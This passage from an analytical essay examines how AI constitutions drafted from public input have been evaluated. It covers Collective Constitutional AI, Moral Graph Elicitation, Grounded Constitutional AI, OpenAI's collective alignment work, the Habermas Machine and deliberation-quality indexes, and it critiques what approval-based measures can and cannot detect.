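In the model so far, a draft has the same quality for everyone. If an ideal-attitude theory like Railton's is true, a draft may be better for some people than for others. Suppose its quality is 60 for the tuning group and 50 for the held-out group, with a shared appeal of 15 and no group-specific appeal. The ratings are 75 and 65, as in the first example, but now the 10-point gap comes from a difference in how well the draft serves the two groups.

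Developers often treat disagreement as error because in many tasks it is. According to Stanford HAI, a research institute, people rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, and when they do, someone has often made a mistake. But the institute says up to a third of expert annotators disagree about whether an average online comment is toxic, often because they have different views of the right answer.

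An unselected comparison draft helps only partly. If the gap is 3 points for that draft and 10 for the selected one, selection has made the draft favor the tuning group, but the comparison doesn't show how. The selected draft may use flattering language, or it may give long-standing residents something they really want at the newcomers' expense. The second would be unfair even if the long-standing residents have judged their own interests correctly.

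To learn more, the town can show each group the other's reasons and ask everyone to vote again. If long-standing residents lower their ratings after reading that a newcomer could miss an eviction deadline, they had probably overlooked a flaw. If newcomers raise their ratings after learning about an exception for emergencies, they had probably misread the draft. If both groups understand the rule and the gap remains, they may want different things. Revising the draft further to raise average approval could then hide the conflict by making the rule vaguer.

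Roberts and Escobar argue that different verdicts from different places need not be a problem, because local juries exist partly to draw on local knowledge and priorities. They find it harder to decide which population should answer a given question. Newcomers have to live with the chatbot's rules, so their votes should count toward adopting them even when they disagree with everyone else. A critic in another country may find a serious flaw that every resident missed, but has no comparable claim to decide whether the town should value speed over privacy.

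## What have experiments in drafting AI constitutions measured?

Since 2023, several research teams have drafted constitutions for AI from the views of large groups of people, and some have trained models on the results. Like the town, these teams had no answer key to check their drafts against. Most judged their constitutions by approval, though some called it something else, such as fairness or wisdom. A few also tested how the trained models behaved, which can reveal effects that nobody noticed when reading the text.

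### Principles chosen by vote

In the best-known of these experiments, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), people wrote the principles. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's short statements. They submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and those they judged irrelevant, which left 275.

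They then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into opinion groups according to how they had voted, and found two. A statement's score is the product of the agreement rates in the groups:

consensus score = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

Suppose 95 percent of a large group and 40 percent of a small one agree with a statement. If the large group makes up nine-tenths of the participants, overall agreement is 89.5 percent, but the consensus score is 0.38 (0.95 × 0.40). The researchers kept statements that scored above 0.723, so a statement supported by exactly 85 percent of each group would fall just short, at 0.7225. They chose this cutoff so that the public constitution would have 95 distinct ideas, as many as the one Anthropic had written for its Claude models.

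*Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The consensus score gives a minority some protection, but only if its members vote differently enough for the software to put them in a separate group. When there are only two groups, a minority of 5 percent is usually counted as part of one of them.

The score also favors statements that are too vague to object to. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, point out that one of the resulting principles was to choose the response with "the most good qualities". Vague principles avoid dissent for the same reason that they avoid contradictions. Participants voted on one sentence at a time, so nobody ratified the constitution as a whole or said which principle should take priority when two conflicted, and the researchers left those trade-offs to the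 model.

Huang and colleagues next trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, with the same data, settings and random seeds, so that only the constitution differed. The two models had almost the same abilities. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge and language understanding, the public model scored 72.3 percent and the other scored 72.4 percent. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the public model scored 85.6 percent and the other scored 85.2 percent. People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful.

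The model trained on Anthropic's principles scored 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, which means it would win about 53 percent of direct comparisons. The difference was barely significant. However, the paper's table calls this score "harmfulness", and if that label is correct, the result would be reversed.

The clearest difference was in social bias, where the public model had lower bias scores on all nine dimensions tested, including age, disability, religion and nationality. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* takes the public model's equal or better performance as a sign that more democratic alignment is possible. The result does show that a model can be trained on principles from the public without an obvious loss of ability, but whether it shows that those principles were better depends on what the bias test measures.

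### What a bias benchmark says about a constitution

The test, called BBQ, uses questions about short passages that don't give enough information to answer them. For example, a passage might describe an older and a younger person at a help desk, followed by the question of which one couldn't use a phone. A model shows bias if it answers with a stereotype instead of answering that there isn't enough information.

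Researchers at Anthropic had used BBQ before, and the company's constitution already discouraged discrimination, so the test measured a value the developers held before they consulted anyone. The public held it too. Many of its principles were about impartiality, and it emphasized accessibility for people with disabilities more than the company did. The result suggests that the public's constitution moved the model further toward an aim the two groups shared. This is evidence in favor of that constitution, because hardly anyone defends relying on stereotypes, and it doesn't depend on whether participants liked the constitution.

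But the bias score covers only one value. A constitution that let a chatbot pass residents' questions to advertisers could get the same bias score as one that forbade it. If the public had cared about something Anthropic had no test for, the evaluation would not have shown whether the constitution succeeded or failed at it.

The public model's lower bias scores may also partly reflect a general reluctance to commit to an answer. On a separate set of survey questions, it declined to give an opinion more often than the other model did, and declining is the right answer to an unanswerable question. A model that always said "I can't tell" would show no bias on such questions but would be useless. Huang and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution, so more training runs would be needed to show how much the scores vary by chance.

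The survey questions came from OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with those of Americans across the political spectrum. The public model resembled every political group less than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to its refusals, which probably came from the principles about impartiality. The public's own principles made the model worse if a good model shares the public's opinions, but better if a good model stays out of political arguments, as those principles seem to require. Someone has to choose between these standards before the score can be used to judge whether the model improved.

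A model's behavior can also be a poor guide to a constitution because the model may not follow it. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely their models followed their constitutions, but they noticed some differences that matched the texts. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the scientific consensus, while the other model refused to answer. In February 2025, OpenAI described a growing set of test cases that it uses to check whether its models follow its Model Spec. Such a check helps to distinguish a bad principle from failed training, but a chatbot that sent people facing eviction to a high-interest lender would pass if its constitution required it.

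Other research has since used the public constitution as a standard. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) started with the people who had rated chatbot replies for the PRISM dataset. They used a lottery to choose a panel of 145 who matched the American population on seven characteristics, such as age and education. They then trained small models on the panel's preferences, and GPT-5.2 judged how well the models' behavior fitted the constitution's 75 clauses. The models trained on the panel's preferences fitted the clauses better than models trained on everyone's ratings.

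This is useful evidence that two methods of consulting the public lead to broadly similar results. But Sana and colleagues treat a document that won approval in 2023 as the answer key. If participants overlooked a problem, a model that repeats their mistake gets a higher score.

### Votes on which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues thought that votes on short statements produce slogans, and that averaging the votes ignores how people's values improve with experience. In their alternative, Moral Graph Elicitation, people judge which of two values is wiser in a particular situation. They tried it with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, or someone asking what weapons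 the January 6th rioters used.

GPT-4 first interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to when it answers, then condensed the conversation into a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to attend to. The researchers report that 97 percent of participants ended up with a card, including some who began with a slogan.

One published transcript shows how an AI drafter can lose part of what someone means. A participant who had called abortion murder received a card saying that the chatbot should help users "adhere to their religious beliefs". The participant objected that this would encourage people to follow false religions, and finally accepted the card "only with fellow Christians". GPT-4 then submitted the card, and the transcript shows no change to its wording, so a record of the participant's approval is accurate only if it includes that condition.

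After merging duplicates, the researchers had 85 values. GPT-4 then looked for pairs in which one value might improve on the other, and wrote short stories about someone who moved from one to the other. In one story, a person who wanted to instill discipline comes to see that curiosity is a better way to reach the same goal, a sense of achievement. Each participant read three stories and said whether the character had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers added an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context. They call the resulting network, which had 100 arrows, a moral graph.

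To find the winning values, they used PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders created to rank web pages. In its usual form, the score of a value v is:

score(v) = 0.15 + 0.85 × the sum of score(u) ÷ out(u)

The sum covers every value u with an arrow to v, and out(u) is the number of arrows that leave u. Suppose five values each have one arrow to A, and A has one arrow to D. The five have no incoming arrows, so each scores 0.15. A scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 5 × 0.15, or about 0.79. D scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.79, or about 0.82, so it ranks above A even though it has one incoming arrow and A has five.

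Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to asking everyone for the best person they know, and then following the recommendations. The method can select a value that few people thought of. But the outcome in this example depends entirely on the comparison between A and D, so if GPT-4 told that story too persuasively, the method selects the wrong value.

The paper's main evidence that people accept the results is that about 89 percent of participants felt the process represented them well. Participants were also shown their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 percent agreed that theirs had ended up in a fair position. An appendix describes this second result as people endorsing the wiser value ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, because a participant can accept the position as fair without agreeing that the other value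 is wiser.

The first figure measures approval of the process, and the second measures approval of its outcome. The researchers also ran two Polis consultations with 300 people each, and Moral Graph Elicitation got higher ratings than Polis on the questions the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy. The higher ratings may reflect better values, but a chatbot that spends several minutes asking people about their lives could make them feel represented regardless of how their answers are used.

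### Do "wiser" votes measure more than approval?

The researchers claim that the method brings out expertise without anyone having to choose the experts. In the conversations about abortion, they found 60 participants who said they had had one or considered it. The most common value among them was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22 percent of those participants' conversations. As the researchers included more participants' votes, this value rose toward the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes.

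This pattern rests on one value for one question. The 60 conversations contained 20 different values, and what happened to the other 19 matters just as much. The contrast with direct votes also shows that the rise depended on the counting rule. If the pattern held generally, it would help with the credentials problem, because other people would have recognized what experience had taught. Even then, it would show that the method favors experienced people's values without showing that those values are better, since experience of a decision doesn't guarantee good judgment about it.

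There are still reasons to think a "wiser" vote is more informative than an ordinary one. A participant has to compare two values in a specific situation and consider a reason for moving from one to the other, which is closer to what an ideal-attitude theorist cares about than a quick reaction to a sentence. The votes were also largely consistent, with only one small cycle in the whole graph. More cycles would be likely if people had answered at random or if each political camp had backed its own side.

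GPT-4 chose which pairs to compare and wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. If it usually proposed changes in one direction, the graph would be orderly even if participants agreed with almost everything they read, because the order would come from how GPT-4 ranks values by wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the stories are open to this kind of bias and that nobody yet knows how much a convincing story can sway people.

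A simple experiment could test whether participants' votes reflect the values or the persuasiveness of the stories. For each pair of values, an AI system writes two equally persuasive stories, one for each direction of change. For example, one character moves from discipline to curiosity and another moves from curiosity to discipline. Different participants read each story. Suppose 65 percent say the first character became wiser. If 60 percent say the same about the second, the votes mostly measure how persuasive the stories are. If only 20 percent do, the values make a large difference. The experiment could also include changes for the worse, such as a parent who gives up patience for intimidation.

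Even with a good result, "wiser" votes would still be a kind of approval, because voters who share a prejudice may see its spread as moral growth. But they would be a better kind, less sensitive to wording and more closely tied to reasons.

In another test from the same study, participants judged whether values from other people's cards were wise to apply to the question they themselves had chosen. They selected 38.2 percent of the cards written for the same question and 38.3 percent of those written for a different one. The researchers conclude that the values generalize to new situations, but the result could also mean that the cards are so broad that they suit almost any situation, which is the fault the researchers find in Polis statements. Trained models might have helped to decide between these explanations, but the study stopped after building the graph.

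### A constitution drafted from people's reasons

Grounded Constitutional AI is the closest of these experiments to the town's situation, because an AI system writes the principles and people judge the finished text. Bell and colleagues started with a dataset in which people compared chatbot replies and explained their choices, and a survey in which people described in their own words how AI should behave. GPT-4.1 models turned these comments into candidate principles. Software grouped similar candidates, and a model summarized the most central ones in each group.

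The researchers then kept five principles from each source. From the first, they chose the five that best predicted which replies people had preferred. From the second, they chose five from the groups whose members were most alike, treating this similarity as a rough sign of consensus. No participant approved any principle at this stage.

They proposed nine criteria for judging the result, which they drew from legal and political theory:

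- Moral grounding, fairness and consensus concern whether people have reason to accept the rules.
- Generality, clarity and coherence concern whether the rules are well made.
- Feasibility, constancy and faithfulness concern whether an AI system can follow them, whether they will last, and whether they resist distortion.

The list covers much more than a yes-or-no vote, but the scores on every criterion came from people's ratings. Some of the criteria don't need ratings. An organizer can test coherence by searching for rules that conflict, clarity by asking readers what a rule permits, feasibility by having a model apply the rule, and faithfulness by paying someone to find a loophole. Human judgment is much harder to replace for moral grounding.

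In the first survey, 51 people compared the new constitution with a baseline that an earlier method had inferred from people's choices but not their reasons.

| Question | Favored the new constitution | Favored the baseline | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better for me personally | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Better for governing AI in the United States | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 |
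| Consensus | 25 | 10 | 16 |

Bell and colleagues report win rates of 96 percent for moral grounding, 74 percent for coherence and 71 percent for consensus, but these leave out ties. Only about half of the participants rated the new constitution higher on coherence or consensus.

The baseline was also easy to beat on moral grounds because its ten principles were nearly all about style, such as "Use clear structure with paragraphs and elaboration." The new constitution included instructions to avoid false or harmful information and to act without bias. All 70 written comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the new constitution. The survey shows that people notice when a constitution leaves ethics out, but it gives little evidence of how they would choose between two that both include it.

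A second survey asked 50 other people to rate principles one at a time, and the new constitution's advantage disappeared. The two sets of principles scored about the same on most criteria. The baseline scored clearly higher on fairness, averaging 4.33 out of 5 compared with 4.08 for the new constitution. The reported margin of error suggests the baseline also had a small advantage on faithfulness.

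Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts, but a plainer explanation is that ratings of separate principles can't detect an omission. A reader who sees only "Use clear structure" has no reason to object to it, and can't tell that it is surrounded by nine similar rules, none of which mentions harm. The Polis votes had the same weakness, as would a town's line-by-line vote on its draft.

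Bell and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each constitution. The two models scored almost the same on MMLU (62.4 and 62.1 percent) and on BBQ, the test where the public constitution had stood out. An organizer who relied on these benchmarks would have concluded that the choice of constitution made no difference.

The researchers then gave both models 100 requests designed to provoke harmful answers. They classified 37 percent of the baseline model's answers as containing harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 11 percent of the other model's. This comparison revealed a serious effect of the missing principles without depending on whether anyone liked either text. It is limited because the researchers classified the answers themselves and took the requests from the same dataset as the training prompts. But it suggests that the town should test its own drafts by running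 the chatbot on difficult questions that residents might really ask.

### Asking people about behavior instead of principles

People's judgments of abstract principles can change with the wording, so one alternative is to show them what a model would do. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects. A reasoning model ranked the same replies according to the company's Model Spec, which the participants didn't read, and OpenAI compared the two rankings. The rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

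The 80 percent figure measures how well people's preferences match one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI notes that this model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the text. It might agree with people fairly often even without the Spec. Researchers could test how much of the agreement came from the document by having the model rank the replies again with no Spec, or with one that gave opposite instructions.

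OpenAI also used the disagreements to draft changes. In one procedure, a reasoning model proposed new wording and kept the proposals that brought the model's rankings closer to people's. This optimizes AI-drafted values for approval, which risks a Goodhart gap. The participants had judged each reply in isolation, so they might favor a more permissive rule on erotica without thinking about children's safety. In a second procedure, a researcher wrote the proposals, and a model checked them against the reasons participants had given. The researcher noticed that people wanted the chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated procedure had missed.

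OpenAI staff then decided which changes to adopt. They could consider dangers no participant had seen, such as large-scale political manipulation, but they also worked for the company whose products the rules would restrict. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants. It acknowledges that it would need to ask people about the changes and their effects on the model to find out whether it had understood the participants correctly.

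The follow-up study *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) included a better check. The researchers took criteria that the same participants had written or rated, such as whether a reply about universal basic income cites real trials, and combined the ratings into a score for any new reply. To test the score, they had 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. In both groups, people preferred the reply with the higher score a little more than 60 percent of the time.

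The score matched the group's combined ranking on about 75 percent of comparisons. A group's preference is easier to predict than an individual's. If 65 percent of people prefer one reply, a score that ranks that reply higher will be right about the group but wrong about the other 35 percent of its members.

The new participants served as a held-out group, and their results suggest that the criteria also suited people who had not written them. But the study tested how well the criteria predict approval, and Hitzig and colleagues caution that "a higher score is not always better" because the criteria include the participants' biases and may conflict with principles such as safety. Their shorter set of criteria, which removes conflicts, often reflects the group's dominant views.

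### Constitutions in simulations

Some newer experiments use AI agents in place of people. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, had six families of language models draft constitutions for an imagined community of AI agents. In each session, one model played several characters, such as an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian, who debated and voted. The 40 sessions produced 627 clauses. Every constitution prohibited the "digital slavery" of AI agents, and about six core themes drew little dissent except from a character whose role was to oppose.

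This agreement is weak evidence of quality because one model cast all the votes in a session and different models may share errors. Beyond the common core, the models strongly favored different topics. One devoted half of its clauses to the mental autonomy and expression of AI agents, while another devoted 12 percent. None reliably added provisions about humans unless prompted.

Ricaud and Galushko also measured each clause's novelty by how much its wording and concepts differed from those in human constitutions and digital-rights law. Novelty doesn't show whether a clause is good or bad. They conclude that the models can assist human lawmakers but not replace them.

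Simulations make some controls easy. *Collective Constitutional AI* compared two constitutions with each other, so it can't show how a model would behave without either. *Internal vs. External* (2026) includes a condition without a constitution. It places AI agents in simulated games with no constitution, with one that the agents amend by majority vote, or with one that an evolutionary process produces, and keeps the other conditions the same. The designers of a game can also define a good outcome in advance, whereas a real town has no predefined measure of one.

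*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup et al., 2026) proposes that citizens and a smaller deliberative body keep revising a national AI constitution. It simulates a different danger, that people acting in bad faith might capture this process. In the simulation, the process withstood capture when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as well-meaning people held 75 percent of the seats in the deliberative body. Since the simulation specifies who means well, it can't test whether well-meaning people choose good principles.

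Beltoft and colleagues' proposal for handling disagreement may be more useful to the town. Polis voting drops a statement that one group rejects, so the final text shows less disagreement than exists among the people who produced it. Beltoft and colleagues would instead mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include the minority's wording beside the majority's if the dispute persists after informed discussion, divides identifiable groups and concerns values rather than facts. The record would also show whether one group's position kept losing.

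### What each measure could detect

| Measure | Is it approval? | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on separate principles | Yes | Principles that a large opinion group rejects | Omissions, vagueness and conflicts between principles |
| Votes on which value is wiser | Yes, of a change from one value to another | Values that people would give up for a reason | Bias in the AI-written stories |
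| Ratings of fairness and representation | Yes, of the process and its outcome | Participants who feel ignored | Bad values from a process that people liked |
| Choices between whole constitutions | Yes | Gaps in one text that the other fills | Gaps that both texts share |
| Ratings of clarity, coherence and other criteria | Yes | Flaws that readers notice | Misunderstandings and loopholes that they don't notice |
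| Rankings of replies by new participants | Yes, from a held-out group | Criteria that suit only the people who wrote them | Errors that both groups share |
| Tests of knowledge and math | No | Abilities lost in training | Nearly everything about values |
| Bias benchmark | No, but it applies a value chosen in advance | Reliance on stereotypes | Harm to any other value |
| Replies to harmful requests | No, but researchers judge the replies | Dangerous behavior that the text fails to prevent | Harms that the requests don't cover |
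| Fit between behavior and constitution | No, but the text itself may have won its place by approval | Principles that training failed to instill | Mistakes in the principles |
| Simulated bad-faith participants | No | A process that a hostile group could capture | Poor choices by people who mean well |

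## Can good deliberation serve as the standard?

Most of the teams that drafted constitutions judged them by asking people what they thought of the result. Another approach is to look at how people reached their verdict. If residents heard the main arguments, could speak freely and took one another's reasons seriously, the town might accept their principles because of the process behind them. It could also let an AI system write the draft, then compare the draft with what careful deliberators conclude. On procedural accounts of value, a good enough process makes its conclusions right, while on other accounts it is only evidence that they are right, since people who deliberate well should make fewer mistakes.

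The best-known format is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, and bring them together to discuss it in small groups and question experts who disagree. Then they repeat the survey. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) explains that the aim is to learn what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider a question more deeply.

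However the town uses deliberation, it has to tell good deliberation from bad. Researchers have tried to do this by scoring what participants say to each other and by measuring how well participants' reasons fit their preferences.

### Scoring what people say

*Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the Discourse Quality Index, which takes its criteria from Habermas's account of how people should argue about norms. Coders score the parts of each speech in a transcript that say what should or should not be done. They use seven categories: free participation, level of justification, appeals to the common good, respect for the groups a policy would help, respect for other people's demands, respect for counterarguments, and efforts to find a compromise.

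The level of justification runs from 0 to 3. In the town's debate, the coding might look like this:

- "The chatbot shouldn't pass on questions about debt" scores 0, because the speaker gives no reason.
- Adding "because people in debt need help" raises the score to 1. This is a reason, but the speaker doesn't connect it to the demand.
- "Because people in debt stop asking for help if they fear exposure" scores 2, since it explains the connection.
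- A speech with two complete reasons scores 3.

Coders can do all this without deciding who is right, which is useful when there is no answer key, but it also means that a false argument can score well. For example, if a resident says that sharing questions will speed up answers because the bus company knows its own timetable, coders would count that as a complete justification, even though some of the "service partners" are advertisers.

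The index also leaves out sincerity, which Habermas considered essential, because coders can't observe what a speaker really thinks. A company's representative could therefore earn high scores for polite, well-argued speeches that hide the company's interest. Steenbergen and colleagues wanted to measure the quality of debate so that researchers could find out whether good debate leads to good decisions.

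### Comparing reasons with preferences

The Deliberative Reason Index uses surveys instead of transcripts. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) use it to measure whether the members of a group connect reasons to policies in the same way. Participants privately rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank a smaller set of policies. Two people's policy rankings should differ about as much as their ratings of the considerations do, so a group can score well even if its members disagree.

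The calculation has four steps:

1. For each pair of people, find the correlation between their ratings of the considerations. It is 1 if they put them in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders.
2. Do the same for their rankings of the policies.
3. Take the difference between the two correlations, ignoring its sign.
4. Average these differences over all pairs, double the result and subtract it from 1.

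Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives a formula equivalent to this:

DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |correlation on considerations − correlation on policies|

Suppose three residents rank four considerations: privacy for people in debt, knowing who reads a question, fast answers, and low cost. Ana ranks them in that order. Ben swaps the last two, and Cara reverses Ana's order.

They also rank three policies, under which the chatbot never shares questions, shares them with permission, or shares them freely. Ana's order is never, permission, freely, and Cara's is again the reverse. Ben thinks the partners are just the bus company, so he ranks the policies permission, freely, never. During the discussion he learns about the advertisers and changes his order to permission, never, freely.

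| Pair | Correlation on considerations | Correlation on policies, before | Difference, before | Correlation on policies, after | Difference, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | −0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ana and Cara | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Ben and Cara | −0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

Before the discussion, the differences add up to 2.6 over three pairs, so the index is 1 − 2 × 2.6 ÷ 3, or −0.73. Afterward they add up to 0.6, and the index is 0.6. It has risen sharply even though Ana and Cara still disagree about everything. (Flechtner gives the range of the index as −1 to 1, but the formula can produce scores below −1.)

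Now suppose that nobody mentions the advertisers, and a confident speaker instead persuades Ben that people in debt don't mind who reads their questions. He keeps his original ranking of the policies but reorders the considerations, putting fast answers first, then knowing who reads a question, then low cost, then privacy. His correlation on considerations becomes −0.4 with Ana and 0.4 with Cara, and the index rises to 0.87. Ben's reasons now fit his preferences better than they did when he corrected his mistake, because he has changed his reasons to suit a policy he misunderstands.

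The index has this weakness because it doesn't measure whether considerations are true or important. If everyone in the town ranked advertising income first and wanted the chatbot to send people facing eviction to a lender, the index would be a perfect 1.

### What happened in real forums

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index before and after 19 deliberative forums, most of them citizens' juries and similar groups of laypeople. The index rose in 16 of them, and the average gain was 0.113. The index falls between 0 and 1 for most forums, so this is a substantial change.

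The most dramatic case was a jury of 12 people in Queensland, Australia, whose index rose from −0.07 to 0.49 after they discussed a disputed road through the Daintree rainforest. The jurors had already largely agreed on the considerations, but misleading claims from both sides of the public debate had kept them from applying those considerations to their choice of policy. In another study, in Uppsala, Sweden, the index rose in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only answered the surveys.

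Group building made the largest difference. Forums improved more when participants began by doing trust-building activities and writing their own rules for the discussion. This mattered most on complex issues. Forums that lasted more days did no better. The evidence is limited because the analysis covers only 387 of the 722 participants and all the forums were in Western countries.

Veri and Niemeyer (2025), in *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, added three Swiss forums and found an average improvement of 0.89 standard deviations. However, forums tended to show weak or negative changes when they involved voting, included people with a direct stake in the outcome, or had a strong influence on policy. This is a concern for the town because its residents are supposed to ratify the draft by voting. Veri and Niemeyer suggest that people who expect a vote may concentrate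 on winning it. But there were only 22 forums, and voting was closely related to group building, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The town could reduce the risk by asking deliberators for a report with their reasons, then letting all residents vote later.

### Good discussion with little change

Flechtner's results show that the two indexes can diverge. The results come from 1,980 simulations in which five AI agents answered surveys on subjects from 12 real citizens' assemblies. In two-thirds of the simulations, the agents also deliberated. Their discussions averaged 2.94 out of 4 on an automated version of the Discourse Quality Index, compared with 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll.

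The agents' reasoning as a group hardly improved. Even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their Deliberative Reason Index rose by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. It fell on some ethically contested subjects, such as Swiss healthcare reform.

The agents also started with only about a third of the human groups' diversity of views, so they had few real disagreements to work through. Flechtner tried to fix this in a small pilot by giving agents value profiles based on participants' answers. The agents' opinions became more diverse than people's, but the index still didn't improve.

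These comparisons are rough because the human discourse scores and the human surveys come from different events. They are still a good reason not to accept a polite, well-argued transcript as proof that a group has reasoned well together. They are also a reason not to replace the town's deliberators with simulated residents, even though that would be much cheaper.

### The Habermas Machine and its critics

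The Habermas Machine is the most prominent attempt to have AI mediate between real people, and its developers trained it to maximize group approval. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a randomly chosen participant whom the researchers trained and offered a bonus for winning. The groups preferred the machine's statements 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words versus 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers corrected for length.

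The researchers also asked 155 judges from outside the groups to rate the statements. The judges found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical and better at capturing the majority's view. The ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarizing. The paper's summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities the judges rated higher.

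This is a better check than the participants' votes because the statements didn't include the judges' own opinions. It supports the claim that the machine writes well, but not that it is fairer than a human mediator. The researchers' own analysis of the texts is more encouraging about minorities, who made up 29 percent of a group on average. Minority opinions received an average weight of 36 percent in the machine's revised statements.

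Group members also agreed more afterward. The gap between the majority's and minority's shares of a group widened by about 8 percentage points, and in one set of groups the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement didn't change in a comparison condition where people only read and rated one another's opinions, so exposure to other views doesn't explain the effect. But people in that condition never talked to each other either, so the experiment doesn't show how the machine compares with an ordinary conversation.

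Critics argue that agreement is the wrong thing to measure. In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra points out that the researchers tracked agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to trust, respect or understand each other. The machine may just have found wording that everyone could accept while the underlying conflict remained. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) objects that the machine's design overvalues agreement and reduces people's role to producing and rating opinions in private. Flechtner claims only that the data can't show whether people worked through their differences or accepted a convenient phrase, not that the result is wrong.

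In a 2026 paper responding to this kind of criticism, the developers, Tessler and colleagues, accept that private, written mediation largely lacks the trust and empathy that people can build face to face. They consider it an open question whether a good proposal requires these, though they think a lack of trust could make a policy harder to carry out. Keeping people apart also has advantages, since nobody has to please the group or defend an unpopular view in public. In surveys after the 2024 experiments, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one.

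They also use "common ground" to mean whatever people accept for the purposes of a discussion, which can include a clear statement of where they disagree. This is weaker than shared belief.

The reply is reasonable if the town wants a starting point for negotiation. It is less convincing if the town wants to use the group's endorsement as a sign of quality, because people who say they have learned about other views may be wrong about that. It would be better to test this directly by having each resident write the best case for the opposing side before and after the process, and having people on that side rate its accuracy. If endorsement rose but these ratings didn't, that would support Sætra's suspicion.

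### A chatbot that asks questions

An AI system can also prepare people to talk to each other without writing anything for them to approve. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Participants read a short, neutral introduction to a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Some then spent seven minutes talking with a chatbot that asked about their views, their assumptions and how an opponent might reason. Others spent the time answering similar questions in writing, without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video as a control. Each group of three then discussed the policy by text.

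Groups that had talked with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the Discourse Quality Index than the control groups, and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected in writing. About 62 percent of the chatbot groups scored above the median control group. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed at the start, where it was 0.38 standard deviations. Written reflection alone made no detectable difference.

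The researchers used the same model, Gemma 4, as both the chatbot and the judge that produced these scores. If the chatbot encouraged a style of argument that the model also rates highly, the scores would overstate the improvement. The researchers compared the judge's scores with those of a different model, had people check 108 messages, and reported good agreement. A further test could use human coders who don't know which groups had talked with the chatbot.

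Better discussion didn't change people's minds more overall. From start to finish, opinions moved by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale in the chatbot groups, 0.76 after written reflection and 0.79 in the control groups, and the average direction was the same. The chatbot only made some of the change happen earlier. During the seven-minute preparation, 30 percent of its users shifted their position, compared with 17 percent of people who watched the video.

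Li and colleagues consider this reassuring, since it suggests that the chatbot didn't steer people toward a particular view. But it also means that the quality of discourse clearly improved with no visible change in people's average views. A town that improved its residents' discussions this way could expect better arguments, but it would have no evidence from this experiment that their verdict on the draft would be better.

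### Deliberative polls as a benchmark

Hewitt and colleagues use deliberation to judge chatbots' influence on people's opinions. When a chatbot changes someone's mind, it is hard to tell whether it has informed or manipulated them, especially on a political question with no agreed answer. Hewitt and colleagues propose comparing the change with how opinions shift in a deliberative poll. If both move opinion in the same direction, that is some reason to think the chatbot's influence is benign.

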